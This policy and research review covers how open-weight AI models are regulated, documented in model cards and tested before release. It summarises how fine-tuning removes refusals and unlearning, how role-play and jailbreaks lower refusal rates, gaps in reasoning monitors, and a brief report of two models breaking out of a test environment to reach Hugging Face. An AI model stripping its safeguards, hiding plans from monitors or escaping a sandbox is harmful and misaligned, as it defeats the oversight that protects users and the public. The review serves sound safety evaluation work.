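According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. If Alibaba sells a chatbot based on Qwen in Europe, the AI Office supervises both. If a German manufacturer builds a product on Qwen, supervision of the product generally stays with national authorities, many of which aren't ready. Citing a European Parliament briefing, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had notified the Commission of a single contact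 point by March 2026. This lack of readiness matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because open-weight models usually reach people through other companies' products.

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Downstream companies can also file complaints about a provider's documentation. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline covers the original DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after the duties began to apply.

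Enforcement has started gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first choice before using its formal powers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people for this work, with 36 in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

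No action against an open-weight or Chinese developer seems to have been reported. This is weak evidence that none has taken place, because dialogue with a developer can happen in private. Public criticism of the Office has mostly concerned a closed developer. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

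The list of signatories is a better guide to where friction may arise. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed several companies that publish open weights, including Mistral, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. It did not list Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way how they comply, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information. A Chinese developer with an exempt model has little to show beyond its copyright policy and data summary. One with a systemic-risk model would have to justify its whole approach to safety without relying on the code.

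Chinese developers have also not joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. That code concerns Article 50 of the Act, which covers chatbots, deepfakes and other AI outputs and has no exemption for open-source systems.

### American state laws

Four state laws are relevant:

| Law | Who must comply | Main documents | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency report for each new model; safety framework from the larger companies | 1 January 2026 |
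| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Summary of training data | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. When a developer above the compute threshold releases a model, it must publish the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, types of output and a way to contact the company. A developer that is also above the revenue threshold must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. All of this is public, unlike the EU's technical documentation, so it is more useful to someone who has downloaded a model.

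The difficulty is that the compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Model A used one-eleventh of the training compute needed to reach it. On the figures above, gpt-oss-120b used about one twenty-seventh, and even the largest Llama 3.1 model used less than half. Some open-weight models from 2026 may have crossed the threshold, but this is hard to confirm because developers rarely publish their training compute.

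SB 53 does cover companies that release open-weight models if they also train larger frontier models. OpenAI, for example, needs a safety framework because of its frontier models. Even if the law had been in effect when OpenAI released gpt-oss, the company would not have had to publish a transparency report for it.

New York's law is similar. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An audit could be valuable for open weights because someone other than the developer would check the safety process before more copies spread. But small companies and companies whose models stay below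 the threshold won't need one.

AB 2013 covers only training data but applies to far more developers. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to the public in California, free or paid. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training data on its website, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the data was collected and how the developer processed it. The developer must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

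Someone who substantially modifies a system also counts as a developer, and fine-tuning can be enough. Model B's maker would therefore probably have to provide a summary in California, even though it has no obligations under Article 53 in Europe. The summary would have to disclose the use of synthetic data, but not necessarily which model generated it. Because the law requires only a "high-level" summary, a developer can comply in a few vague paragraphs. The law sets no penalty of its own.

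### Federal policy

No federal statute appears to require developers to document an open-weight release. Federal policy has mostly encouraged such releases. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor their risks but not restrict the models at that time. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left developers to decide whether to release weights and told agencies to support open models, partly because it wants American models to become global standards.

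In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois still passed its law the following summer. Developers should probably prepare for the state requirements, though a court or Congress could remove them.

Federal agencies can also demand documentation as customers, through procurement rules.

### China

China's main binding rules here are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. When regulators ask, a company that runs a chatbot has to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment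 and a filing with the authorities.

Companies give this information to the government and don't have to release any of it with the weights. DeepSeek or Alibaba may have given Chinese regulators a fairly full account of a chatbot's training data, while developers using the weights, inside or outside China, have only the model card. A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face and runs no service in China may have no documentation duty under the Measures.

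The rules still affect which open-weight models Chinese companies can use. In a 2024 technical document, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, told companies that build public services on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator. Good documentation would not have made an unfiled foreign open-weight model acceptable under that instruction.

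TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is guidance for developers and users and carries no penalties. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already treated open-source release as a separate risk, because anything built on a base model inherits its flaws and criminals can adapt the weights. The framework is useful to developers mainly because it shows what Chinese regulators worry about and may later turn into standards.

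China may also restrict releases directly. The commentary from 虎嗅网 reports that the government is considering limits on exports of frontier models. It suggests that this could deter Chinese companies from committing to European rules, since promoting their weights abroad might bring the restrictions sooner. An export licence would probably require more paperwork than any law discussed here, but that paperwork would go to the government rather than the public.

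### Should openness earn lighter duties?

The Act's recitals give two reasons for the exemption: open models help research, innovation and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is already highly transparent.

The first reason is fairly strong. Paperwork costs money, and a university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for it. If the duties were heavier, some developers would keep their models closed or block European downloads, and European companies would lose access to models they increasingly want. For example, 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software, and that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4.

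Duty (b) exists so that downstream developers can understand a model before they build on it. The practical argument is that they can run any tests they like on an open model using their own hardware, whereas with a closed model they depend on what the provider tells them.

The second reason is much weaker, because weights reveal neither the training data nor the results of earlier tests. The Commission accepts this point for data and copyright, which is why the exemption doesn't cover them. But the point applies equally to most of what duty (a) covers, including the aims of the training and the computing power it used. Islam and Zaman's audit found that developers don't reliably volunteer the information either.

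Chae and colleagues similarly criticize the thresholds because laws that require safety disclosures mostly apply to frontier models. For the many popular models below the thresholds, nobody has to disclose which other models influenced them, where their safety training came from or how they behave in tests.

If the EU abolished the exemption, downstream developers would gain limited additional information. Their part of the form includes little about data beyond its type, broad source and cleaning, and the public training summary should already cover some of that. They would also get a list of the models that the model's developer had modified and, from signatories of the code, answers to questions within 14 days. The form doesn't include test results for anybody, so critics' objections about missing results apply more to Annex XI than to the exemption.

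The AI Office would gain more. Training compute determines whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the exemption removes the routine duty to record that compute for open models whose developers say they fall below the threshold. If A's developer miscounts its synthetic data and puts A at 9 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, no standing document will show the mistake. The Office can ask for information, but it would first have to suspect an error. National authorities have a similar problem when they check a risky product built on A, since the documentation they would normally request through the AI Office need not exist.

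The exemption also has no size limit. It treats Alibaba like a university department as long as the licence is free and the extras are optional, although the argument about costs applies only to the department. It would make more sense to give small developers relief because of their size, and open developers relief only from documenting what they have published. A developer that released its data recipe and evaluation code would then have very little left to document, while one that released only weights would still have to record its training compute, data sources and tests. Most serious developers already have these records, so the added cost would be modest, though some might still stay out of the European market rather than hand them over.

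## What should a model card for open weights contain?

Developers of most open-weight models are legally free to decide what goes in the model card. A good entry helps someone who has only the files and the card make decisions such as whether to use the model for a particular job or which tests to repeat. An entry that applies equally to every language model doesn't help with these decisions.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" template specifically for open weights. They designed it for models that people download, modify and re-upload several times, often losing the documentation on the way. It follows three principles:

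- **Heritage over capability:** the card should concentrate on where a model came from and which other models shaped it.
- **Provenance over benchmarks:** that history matters more than test scores.
- **Operational over declarative:** observations that someone can check should replace statements of principle, such as a commitment to fairness.

### What each field is for

The entries below are invented ones for Model A, the base model in the hypothetical chain.

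| Field | What it helps a reader decide | Useless entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Whether the card describes the file they have | "Model A, latest version" | "Model A 1.2, 3 March 2026, 50 billion active parameters, with a hash for each file" |
| Intended and excluded uses | Whether to build on the model | "For research and commercial use. Please use responsibly." | "For drafting and summarising in English and Spanish. Do not use it to rank job applicants." |
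| Training data | Whether it suits their subject and language, and how far to trust its scores | "A diverse mix of public data" | "30 trillion tokens, 80% from web pages collected up to June 2025. We removed pages containing questions from 12 named benchmarks." |
| Lineage | Which other models' licences and faults to check | "Builds on leading open models" | "Trained from scratch. Model Q scored answers during safety training." |
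| Safety training | Where to look for blind spots | "Aligned with human values" | "People compared 80,000 pairs of answers. Model Q compared 300,000 more, and people checked 2% of those." |
| Behaviour under misuse | Which safeguards to add | "May generate harmful content" | "Refused 96% of 500 harmful requests, and 90% when we reframed them as role play" |
| Known failures | What to work around | "Can make mistakes" | "Invented a citation in about one in five answers about US case law" |
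| Not tested | What to test themselves | (blank) | "We did not test other languages or use with tools." |
| Notice for derivatives | Which results still hold after a change | "Users are responsible for modifications" | "These results apply only to version 1.2. Repeat the misuse tests after fine-tuning, merging or compression." |
| Contact | Where to report a flaw | "Open a discussion" | "A monitored address, a reply within five working days and a public list of confirmed faults" |

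A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a reader can use it to check that the file matches the card.

Chae and colleagues offer three bands for training compute, divided at the EU and California thresholds. The developer should give the estimate as well as the band, since a model as close to a threshold as model A could be on the other side.

Developers find intended uses hard to write. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed could easily state the purpose of an earlier model, which detected empathy in text, but thought a language model was too general to have one. Exclusions are easier to make specific. One card in the study ruled out using the model to assess people for jobs, education or credit. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to make clear that it accepted no liability, but identical text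 can't help anyone choose between the team's models.

The template covers ordinary training data in little detail. It has boxes for whether the developer documented the sources, checked copyright compliance and can provide licensing information, and each can be answered "partially". Someone choosing a model to summarise Portuguese medical records needs to know the data's languages, subjects and dates. Developers sometimes have reasons to omit details. Tang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned copyrighted text in their datasets and competitors who might copy them. Even then, a developer can state that it is withholding the list of sources, which is more informative than omitting the list without comment.

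The lineage section is the most valuable part of the template because it covers models that shaped the new one without sharing any weights with it. The developer names each model that generated training text, supplied answers to imitate or scored answers during training. For each one, the developer also marks what it probably affected (abilities, style, refusals or safety norms) and, if possible, estimates its share of the data. If researchers later discovered that a popular model gave dangerous medical advice, developers who had trained models on its text would know to check them.

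The section on safety training should state who or what judged the model's answers at each stage. In preference training, for example, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and the new model learns from those judgements. If a model was the judge, the developer should name it, compare its capability with the new model's, and give the share of its judgements that people checked. These details matter because the new model may have copied the judge's blind spots, and tests could easily miss them if the same judge graded the tests.

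Chae and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attempts to misuse a model: a direct request, a reworded one, one framed as fiction or role play, a gradual approach over several turns, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals). They also ask how many prompts the developer used, when it ran the test and who or what graded the answers.

Cards that Tang and colleagues collected show the range of current practice. In one, the developers listed general risks, such as stereotypes and errors. In another, the developers of an image-reading model described showing it pictures of people and asking it to write a résumé, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest for each, to see whether its answers varied with gender and race. They also wrote that the model would offer a medical diagnosis when asked, which a company building a health app could act on.

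Developers should never leave the "not tested" field blank. A blank could mean that the developer found no problems, found some and didn't report them, or didn't test. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees left out hallucinations, and another left out toxicity and bias, because they thought these were too hard to measure. If they had said so, readers would have known to run their own tests.

### The card for Model B

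Suppose Model B's developer fine-tuned A to answer customers' questions about household appliances. It used 600,000 examples, and a closed model, X, wrote 400,000 of them. With invented numbers, the main entries might be:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model B 1.0, released 14 September 2026, with a hash for each file | Own records |
| Uses | Questions about appliances, in English. Not for advice on gas or mains wiring. | Own decision |
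| Base model | Model A 1.2, fine-tuned | Own records |
| Training compute | About 2 × 10^20 operations, added to A's 9 × 10^24 | Own estimate; A's card |
| A's training data | See A's card. We know nothing further. | A's card |
| Fine-tuning data | About 600 million tokens: 200,000 examples from our support records and 400,000 from X | Own records |
| X's role | Wrote sample answers. Did not score B's answers. | Own records |
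| Access to X | Provider's API, 2 June to 9 July 2026, under the name "X-large" | Own records |
| Whether the provider changed X in those weeks | Unknown | – |
| X's training data and safety training | Unknown beyond the provider's system card | – |
| Instructions or filters the provider added to X | Unknown | – |
| Human checks of X's text | Staff read a random 4,000 answers and corrected 120 | Own records |
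| Safety training | None of our own. We relied on A's. | Own records |
| Direct harmful requests refused (500 prompts) | A: 96%. B: 88%. | Own test |
| Same requests as role play | A: 90%. B: 71%. | Own test |
| Known failure | Invents part numbers for appliances made before 2015 | Own test |
| Gradual approaches, jailbreaks, other languages | Not tested | – |
| Notice for derivatives | Results apply only to version 1.0. Test again after any change. | – |
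| Contact | A monitored address, with a reply within five working days | – |

B's developer can describe what it asked X for, when it asked, how much text it received and what it did with the text. These details are useful. For example, staff found errors in 3% of the answers they read, so about 12,000 of the 396,000 unread answers probably contain errors too. But no test of B could establish how X's provider trained X, or whether the provider replaced X with a newer version in mid-June.

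The developer should use "unknown" only for things it can't find out, and should list the cause of B's lower refusal rates as "not tested" until it investigates. X's text may have taught B to comply more often, or the fine-tuning itself may have weakened A's safety training. To investigate, the developer could fine-tune two fresh copies of A, one on 200,000 of X's examples and the other on the 200,000 support records, and compare their refusals.

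A third label, "withheld", would also help. Chae and colleagues' template lets a developer describe the source of its synthetic data as "unspecified", so readers can't tell whether the developer doesn't know the source or won't disclose it. B's developer may have a strong reason not to name X, since training on a closed model's output can breach the provider's terms of service, and naming X could give the provider evidence of a breach. If the developer wrote "a closed model, name withheld", readers would know that a closed model influenced B, though they couldn't connect a later warning about X to B.

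### Provenance or test results?

Chae and colleagues make quantitative safety benchmarks optional and strongly recommend every other part of the model card. They argue mainly that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other models influenced its training. They are also wary of "safetywashing", in which a developer publishes figures that look responsible but do little for safety.

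Making the separate benchmark table optional matters less than it sounds, because the strongly recommended section on misuse already has space for refusal rates and jailbreak success rates. Still, a developer could tick "resists role-play jailbreaks" in the misuse section, give no numbers anywhere and have a card that looks nearly complete.

Other researchers put test results first. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to measure what a capable attacker could get out of the weights after modifying them, and consider such tests necessary for an open release. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the model developer Z.ai produced the framework together. Mamirov and colleagues also favour tests. Their safety-heavy scoring scheme gives only one point out of 100 for information about the models that a model depends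 on.

The best argument for including provenance is that only the developer can supply it. Anyone with the weights and enough money can run a refusal test later, but they can't tell from the weights which model wrote the training text. (Some methods can infer a model's base model, though Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat them with some effort.) Lineage also stays true after a model is modified. If model C descends from model A, A will always be its ancestor, but A's refusal rate is weak evidence of how C behaves. Provenance also takes only a few lines to record.

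But a model's lineage is a poor guide to its behaviour. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parents to produce toxic content. The lineage entries in the card for B give readers reason to suspect that refusals have changed, but only a test can show that they fell from 90% to 71% under role play. Most people who download a model can't test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Someone has to run that test before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

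Much of the disagreement comes from having different models in mind. Tse and colleagues focus on models near the frontier and recommend only simplified evaluation for those well below it. Chae and colleagues wrote their template for open-weight models in general, but they too suggest stricter disclosure for more capable ones. It would make sense to require lineage in every card, and to require safety test results as well when a model is near the frontier in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, even if its lineage is well documented. The developer of a small fine-tune could either report results or write "not tested".

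### Reasoning and monitoring

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Tse and colleagues worry that a model could form a harmful plan in its reasoning while its final answer looks harmless. They propose that a card disclose three things:

- whether extended reasoning is on;
- whether the safety monitoring covers the whole chain of reasoning or only the final answer;
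- what risk remains despite the monitoring.

For open weights, the second entry needs to describe the developer's hosted service and the download separately, because the developer's monitoring doesn't come with the weights. B's developer might write: "Reasoning is on by default. Our hosted service checks only final answers, and the download includes no monitor. Our misuse tests also graded only final answers, so B may have worked out harmful details in its reasoning before refusing a request."

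What a model card says about the model's reasoning matters more for an open model, because anyone running the weights can read all of that reasoning. A closed provider can hide it from users.

### NIST's draft standard

NIST is drafting a standard for public documentation of datasets and models. It announced the project in March 2025 and circulated an outline that September. Its first question to reviewers in the *Extended Outline* (2025) was whether the templates struck the right balance between detail and flexibility, including which parts should be compulsory.

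The first full draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) appeared in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. No later version seems to have appeared by early December. After revising it, NIST plans to submit the document to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If INCITS/AI proposes it and the international subcommittee accepts it, members will negotiate the text, with NIST as one of many participants. Use of the draft or any resulting standard would be voluntary.

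The draft has a basic template with eight broad fields for models, of which only identification is compulsory. A more detailed "default profile" divides these into subfields and marks each one required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on circumstances:

| Content of a model card | Status in NIST's default profile |
|---|---|
| Short description; version number of the card itself | Required |
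| Licence | Required if outsiders can get the model under specific terms |
| Contact | Recommended if outsiders can get the model |
| Training; evaluation | Recommended |
| Analysis of risks | Recommended if people have publicly traced harm to this model or similar ones |
| Lineage | Optional |
| Outside evaluation; performance under attack | Optional |

NIST's priorities on lineage and evaluation are thus nearly the reverse of Chae and colleagues'. B's developer could name Model X in the optional lineage field or in a recommended field on synthetic text in the matching profile for datasets. The developer could also skip both fields, leave out every test result and still claim conformity.

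The condition on risk analysis is also odd for open weights, because it is met only after a harm has been publicly documented. By then, people may have downloaded the model thousands of times.

The draft would still fix some problems. To conform, developers would have to put any information that matches a field under that field, so they couldn't put the licence or intended uses under a heading they invented. The dataset profile also covers much of what Chae and colleagues' template omits, including sources, collection dates and the share of synthetic text.

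Any organisation may write its own profile and make fields stricter for a particular kind of model. A profile for open weights could require lineage, a list of what the developer didn't test and a notice for derivatives. This is probably more realistic than persuading an international committee to require these fields for every model.

### Do the readers read it?

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that compulsory disclosure often fails the people it is supposed to help. Chae and colleagues summarise its drawbacks as heavy burdens on those who must comply, less room for more useful information, weaker competition and a wider gap between more and less educated people. They reply that this criticism mostly concerns consumers given documents such as privacy notices, whereas model cards are for technically capable developers.

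That reply is too optimistic, judging by Tang and colleagues' interviews. One experienced developer found long model cards too time-consuming and preferred to read a short description and then try the model. Another said that his users often skipped the documentation and asked questions on the chat service Discord. Two others had worked on detailed sections about bias and limitations. One never received any feedback. The other said that his team had never really had positive feedback, and guessed that most people thought the section was good but unnecessary.

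These are developers' impressions, and the study didn't survey readers separately. But Chae and colleagues' own survey is consistent with them. It found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, which suggests that technical skill doesn't make people read long documents.

A model card should open with a short summary. Chae and colleagues accept that too many items would overwhelm readers, yet their template has well over a hundred checkboxes. The first screen could list the model's lineage, excluded uses, worst known failure and untested areas, with the rest below or in a separate file.

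Disclosure can also help people who never read it. If a hosting company checks lineage before it offers a model, all its customers benefit. Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect that they will have to publish their decisions. They cite no evidence, but the claim is plausible. B's developer might have read more than 1% of X's answers if it had known that the card would include the figure.

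### Who pays for it?

Large companies have specialists to write the difficult parts of a card. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees worked at a company whose ethics team tried to make the model produce offensive content and helped write the section on risks, the only section the developers hadn't written themselves. An academic developer said that the people who build models often have no training in evaluating harm and don't know where to start. His team tested its model informally and could offer only a general warning about hallucination.

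According to Amironesei and Dunietz, many in industry told NIST that standard formats would reduce the time and expertise needed to write documentation. That should help with the writing but not with the testing, which is the expensive part. A fair rule would have small developers record what they already know and mark the rest "not tested". The developer of B could write most of B's card from its own records in an afternoon. The refusal tests would take longer, but a company that can fine-tune a model can afford to run 500 prompts.

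Liability may deter small developers more than the work of documentation does. Some of Tang and colleagues' interviewees feared that describing their data would expose copyright violations, and one asked who would be liable if someone misused his model. A template can't remove these risks, and developers will keep writing vague cards if disclosing details is legally riskier than omitting them.

### Could the details help an attacker?

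Some of the details in a model card could help people misuse the model. Chae and colleagues' template has fields for the least effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards and the most effective method of doing so. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that evaluation results can help attackers as well as legitimate users, and advise developers to leave out information that would make misuse easier.

The effort estimate is worth publishing. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, so attackers learn little from reading that this is also true of B. But a hospital or school learns that it can't rely on a modified copy's built-in refusals.

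A model card should not always include the full method of an attack on the model, particularly if the model could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. For such a model, the developer should publish the kind of attack, its result and its rough cost, but share the prompts, training examples and settings only with vetted testers. The card should state that the developer has withheld these details, so that other researchers know whom to ask.

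## What should be tested before weights are released?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, a test of biological weapons knowledge that asks for long written answers about each stage of creating a biological threat. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The score therefore gave no information about what the model knew. When OpenAI trained a copy of the model further, the copy beat the company's estimate of how human experts would score, which was about 20%.

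Anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so testing only the model as shipped can underestimate what the weights make possible. The worst case is the highest score the model could reach on a test of some dangerous ability after any modification an attacker has the resources to make. Leaving the model unmodified is one of the attacker's options, so the shipped model's score is a lower bound on the worst case and may be far below it.

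A tampering evaluation tests what a model can do after someone has deliberately modified its weights. Strictly speaking, it gives a better lower bound on worst-case behaviour, because testers try only some modifications and one they didn't try might score higher. Tse and colleagues, citing work by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), write that such tests give tighter upper bounds. That is true only in the loose sense that if the testers are much better equipped than any likely attacker, their result will probably exceed what attackers achieve.

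### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public tampering evaluation is the one Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. They tested whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. They also asked whether the release would advance what open-weight models in general could do.

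The testers assumed a strong attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The testers played that role using OpenAI's best training methods. They made one version that no longer refused requests, one that was as capable as possible in biology and another that was as capable as possible in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of them.

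The models tested for comparison were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability level.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline; level with the other open-weight models, within the margin of error |
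| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% and below o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
| Diagnosing failed experiments, using 52 protocols that are not online | Below o3; clearly above the other open-weight models |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3; roughly three to five points above DeepSeek |
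| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than the unmodified model, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

Further training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and browsing seldom helped with them. It failed those tests mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches, which training on hacking problems did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who just kept retrying would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but risky on a live system whose owner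 might notice.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The comparison with other open-weight models is the stronger evidence. The testers did not give DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen the same extra training, so it probably understates what those models could do and overstates how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 has the opposite problem. In biology, the testers used a non-public version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, which they meant as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public version by bypassing its refusals. A score below that limit doesn't show that gpt-oss offered an attacker less than the public version of o3 did.

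The study may also have missed some of what the weights make possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data was limited, that their software tools were simple and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out before training. The result is also over a year old, and a developer repeating the study in December 2026 would have to replace every comparison model and probably find harder tests.

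### How many developers test for tampering?

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models usually estimated harm by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, and many still do. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

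*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a larger review published by the research organisation RAND, similarly argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and compares them with how developers evaluated 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

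The review suggests that the problem goes beyond a few careless companies, and that a long list of safety scores on a model card is poor evidence that anyone tested how the model behaves after tampering. Most of these developers may still have done some safety testing, because the criteria are specific to open-weight models and a family could go through many conventional tests without meeting any of them. The 36 families were not necessarily dangerous either, since many open-weight models are too weak for a worst-case test to find much.

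### Do the safeguards last?

Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards intact and those capabilities after someone removes the safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) to measure it. Tse and colleagues say the evidence shows that the gap widens as models get larger, presumably because larger models have more dangerous knowledge that their refusals normally hide. They therefore advise developers to estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train.

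A release decision should be based on the model's score with its safeguards removed. The gap between that score and the ordinary one shows how misleading the ordinary score would have been, but it is a poor measure of danger on its own. The gap is zero both for a model with no knowledge of pathogens and for one that has extensive knowledge and never refuses requests.

Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, either by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by "unlearning", which is meant to make it forget a subject. Neither holds up well against further training. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone standard versions within dozens of training steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which as few as ten training examples defeated state-of-the-art unlearning. Some newer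 methods are designed to resist tampering, but Casper and colleagues report that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

The developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from counting in different units, since 300 steps use 9,600 examples if each step uses 32. Casper and colleagues list this inconsistency among the unsolved problems, because researchers measure attacks in steps, tokens, computing power or effort.

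There is also good reason to think that the tests themselves can mislead. Tse and colleagues draw this point from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by Qi, Wei and colleagues, which examines how researchers test whether a safeguard survives tampering. Results can depend heavily on the attack's settings, such as how strongly each step changes the weights, so a safeguard that holds under one attack can fail under a slightly different one. Some safeguards that survive repeated fine-tuning also damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer who wants a good result, or who just stops testing early, can therefore get one without building a durable safeguard. It would be better for someone else to choose the attacks, and for the developer to test the model's ordinary abilities alongside the safeguard.

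Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the pretraining data to reduce what a model learned about biological threats. Casper and colleagues' later survey reports that filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and suggests that models built this way can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* and two other studies as evidence that filtering is among the most durable defences and doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

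This is encouraging, but Casper and O'Brien worked on both the experiment and the survey. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, and the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model both with and without relevant documents and a web browser. A few thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle either, because Casper and colleagues note that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder, but nobody seems to know how much harder.

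Filtering also didn't clearly work for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found similar biology scores. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but they find precise comparisons difficult because model cards often omit how much data developers removed.

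Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because defenders need to know much of what attackers know. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a developer's statement of its release policy, treats whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence as a research question. Until researchers answer it, developers of capable coding models should assume that hacking ability will remain in the weights and test for it.

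### Marginal risk

A tampering evaluation might show that a model, once modified, can help someone write malicious software. Whether releasing the model increases the danger depends partly on what that person could already use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how far releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a given risk, relative to existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. It reports a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

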